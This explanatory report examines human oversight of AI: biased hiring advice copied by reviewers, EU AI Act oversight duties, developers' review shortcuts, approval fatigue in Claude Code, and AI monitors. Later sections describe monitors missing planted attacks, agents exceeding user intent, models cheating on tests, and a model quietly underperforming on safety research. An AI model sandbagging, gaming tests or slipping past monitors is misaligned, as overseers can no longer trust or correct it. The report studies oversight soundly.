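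| No white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference when they worked alone, but when the AI's advice was biased, they copied the bias in either direction. Even among people who rated the recommendations as poor, the chance of favouring white applicants for these jobs fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI recommended no white applicants.

The experiment made it easy to defer to the AI. The four main applicants were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by taking the AI's suggestion, and few people would spend their four minutes looking for a reason to disagree. The experiment doesn't show that managers would follow an AI that rejected a clearly better applicant.

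The bias was also hard to notice. If a fair system picked two of the four applicants at random, both would be white one time in six, so a single list with only white names is weak evidence of bias. Each participant saw at most two biased sets of recommendations. A manager who reviews one vacancy at a time would likewise need to keep count across many vacancies to recognise the pattern.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to from twelve pairs of these people. The staff's pay depended on how well one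 of their choices had performed.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but the group was just as likely to follow the generic AI as the second group was to follow the fair one.

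Neither group followed the advice often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The biased advice still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove the professionals' bias by nationality.

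A simple model shows how weak influence can have this effect. Let *h* be the share of decisions in which reviewers would favour a group on their own, *a* the share in which the AI favours it, and *w* the weight reviewers give to the AI. The share in which they favour the group after seeing the advice is

*r* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*h*.

In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, *w*, the weight reviewers gave the AI's recommendations, comes to about 0.81 both when the AI recommended only white applicants and when it recommended none. The 55 percent figure in the European experiment implies a weight of only about 0.1, but even that can change which group reviewers favour. Suppose reviewers alone would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs and the AI recommends her in 20. With a weight of 0.1, they would choose her in 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 52, or about 49 pairs. They would go from slightly favouring women to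 slightly favouring men, even though they ignore the AI most of the time, because it recommends the man in 80 of the 100 pairs.

The two experiments differ in too many respects to say why reliance was so much higher in one. The Europeans had professional experience and money at stake, and their applicants differed in quality. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for more guidance on when to overrule an AI.

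### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this study that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. European law still relies on it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are now due to apply to hiring systems by 2 December 2027.

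The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The European professionals knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and it influenced them anyway. A violation would also be hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that overseers have to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate results, and that it is unclear whose idea of fairness they should apply. Amsterdam's welfare model looked biased against different groups depending on the measure, so an overseer could have cited fairness either to overrule it or to approve it. Without an agreed right answer, a court can't easily tell whether a reviewer deferred to the AI or agreed with it. The paper expects that, for now, only expert testimony could settle the question.

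Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, despite evidence that people often can't. Requiring human review may then do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then decide whether to allow it.

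The kind of policy Green criticises would let the real-estate company tell a court truthfully that a manager reviews every rejection, even if the manager has agreed with the software every time. If the woman won, the company could blame the manager. But the Allegheny workers show that some reviewers catch errors, and a person with authority to reverse a decision is useful to an applicant who complains. Green's demand for evidence is therefore more persuasive than a case against human review in general. An article in The Parliament Magazine makes a similar demand and describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

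An employer could collect this evidence by having managers record their own choice before they see the AI's. Comparing that first choice with the manager's final decision would show how often the AI changed the manager's mind, and in whose favour. This would take more of the managers' time, and many companies buy the software to save that time.

### How developers supervise agents

Someone supervising an agent may have to check every action that led to the result, whereas a reviewer of hiring advice checks one recommendation. Software developers have the most experience of supervising agents because they were among the first to use them daily. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 put a lot of effort into planning the agent's work and reviewing the results but rarely watched the agent run. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They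 noticed trouble indirectly, for instance when a task took unusually long.

One reason is that they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check afterwards. Checking afterwards makes sense for code that a developer can test and undo. It would be less suitable for the recruitment agent, because nobody can take back the emails it sends.

Reviewing the finished work was also difficult. Developers found an agent's code harder to understand than their own, and whenever the agent corrected one mistake they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. One developer who worked on a large shared system still read and approved every line. Others used shortcuts:

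| What developers relied on | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent's plan, as a guide to what it did | The agent may depart from the plan or make choices the plan doesn't mention |
| Passing tests, as proof that the code is correct | The tests may miss the fault, and the agent may have written them itself |
| A quick look at the code and the agent's summary | A small error is easy to miss, and the summary may be wrong |
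| The agent's knowledge of an unfamiliar subject | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary, because nobody could review everything and still save time by using an agent. But some are riskier than others. Models sometimes learn to cheat on tests, so a passed test is weakest as evidence when the agent has cheated. The developer in the last row released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go.

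The recruitment agent's plan might be to search for experienced salespeople, review their profiles and contact the best five. A manager could reasonably approve this plan, but it omits the fact that the agent will stop after 30 profiles. A manager who relied on it would never learn why the woman at number 212 wasn't contacted.

The interviews are more than a year old and cover experienced people at well-funded companies. They can't show how common each shortcut is. Newer agents run for much longer without stopping, so reviewers have more to read at the end and are probably more tempted to take the shortcuts.

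### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this by default until recently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. Users had switched the requests off from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions.

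A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all requests. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to include requests they should refuse.

Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task without telling them what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Even so, the decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

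Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude presents for approval. They may find a plan easier to assess than a single command, or the plans may simply need more correction. If the first explanation is right, companies should ask people fewer, larger questions. But reviewers would then depend even more on the agent keeping to its plan.

### Whether supervision wears down skill

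Mitchell and colleagues think the problem goes beyond tiredness, because extended use of AI also weakens the abilities people need to oversee it, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. A manager who hasn't assessed a résumé unaided for two years may no longer be good at telling when an agent has assessed one badly.

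The evidence for this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill. They also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that those people became worse at finding errors. On the supervision of agents, they rely largely on developers' own accounts, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. These accounts describe boredom, shortcuts and unfamiliarity with the code, any of which could make someone a poor reviewer without a lasting loss of ability.

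Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether the loss lasts, because its testers got worse within a single session and might have recovered after a night's sleep. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same supervisors without AI before they started the work and again many months later.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a hypothetical feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next reviewers even less attentive. Each step is plausible, and the paper cites research showing that people prefer models that agree with them, but it doesn't show that the whole loop has occurred in any deployed system.

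The proposed remedies would help with fatigue even if the skill loss turns out to be small. Companies could rotate reviewers, have them do some of the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for approving as much as possible. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output, as Anthropic did, and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. But these tests amount to surveillance of employees, and a company might use the results to judge their performance instead of improving its oversight.

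### AI monitors

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by no longer asking users to approve most actions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have defaulted to auto mode, an AI check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems outside the user's own. In Anthropic's test, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Its performance didn't decline in long sessions.

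The published figures also show how much a person would add to the check:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| AI check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the AI check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the AI check alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, but they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that got past the AI seem to have looked harmless to people too, so adding an inattentive human reviewer provides less protection than one might expect from two separate checks.

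The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic designed it this way so that an agent couldn't persuade it to approve an action. As a result, the check can work even if the agent's written reasoning omits the real reasons for its actions.

The check did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't necessarily given permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says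 the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

An AI check can greatly reduce the amount people have to read. On ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the earlier version raised a false alarm 0.4 percent of the time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the check catches 83 percent of the dangerous ones. It will flag about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person could examine all 48 carefully, which nobody could do with 10,000. But the check will let about two dangerous actions through, and the person will have no particular reason to look for them.

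A person who reads only flagged actions depends on the monitor to pick out what deserves attention. In Claude Code, the company that makes the agent also makes the monitor and writes its default rules, though customers can change some of them. If similar training gives both models the same blind spot, the monitor may approve the very mistakes the agent tends to make. The person also sees few of the mistakes the monitor misses, and so gets little practice at recognising them.

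Outsiders can test an AI monitor far more thoroughly than they can test a human manager. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted artificial attacks in records of coding sessions and told Anthropic about some of the attacks the monitor had missed. Anthropic then gave the monitor more information about the systems it was protecting. The share of all attacks it missed, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12 to 7 percent. These attacks were more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so 7 percent isn't an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. A regulator could still require tests like this and repeat them whenever the vendor changes the monitor.

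Monitors have more trouble catching misconduct that involves no obviously forbidden action. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it. Poor work can look like an honest failure, but the difference became clear when OpenAI compared the model's performance on matched tasks.

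Discrimination by the recruitment agent would be similarly hard to catch. A check for destructive actions would allow all 50 steps, since the company asked the agent to search a website and send five emails. A monitor that read the whole record would also find nothing wrong with stopping at profile 30. To find the gap between men and women, it would have to compare the agent's choices with the full results of many searches. An AI monitor could do this quickly if the company had kept those results and told it to compare them.
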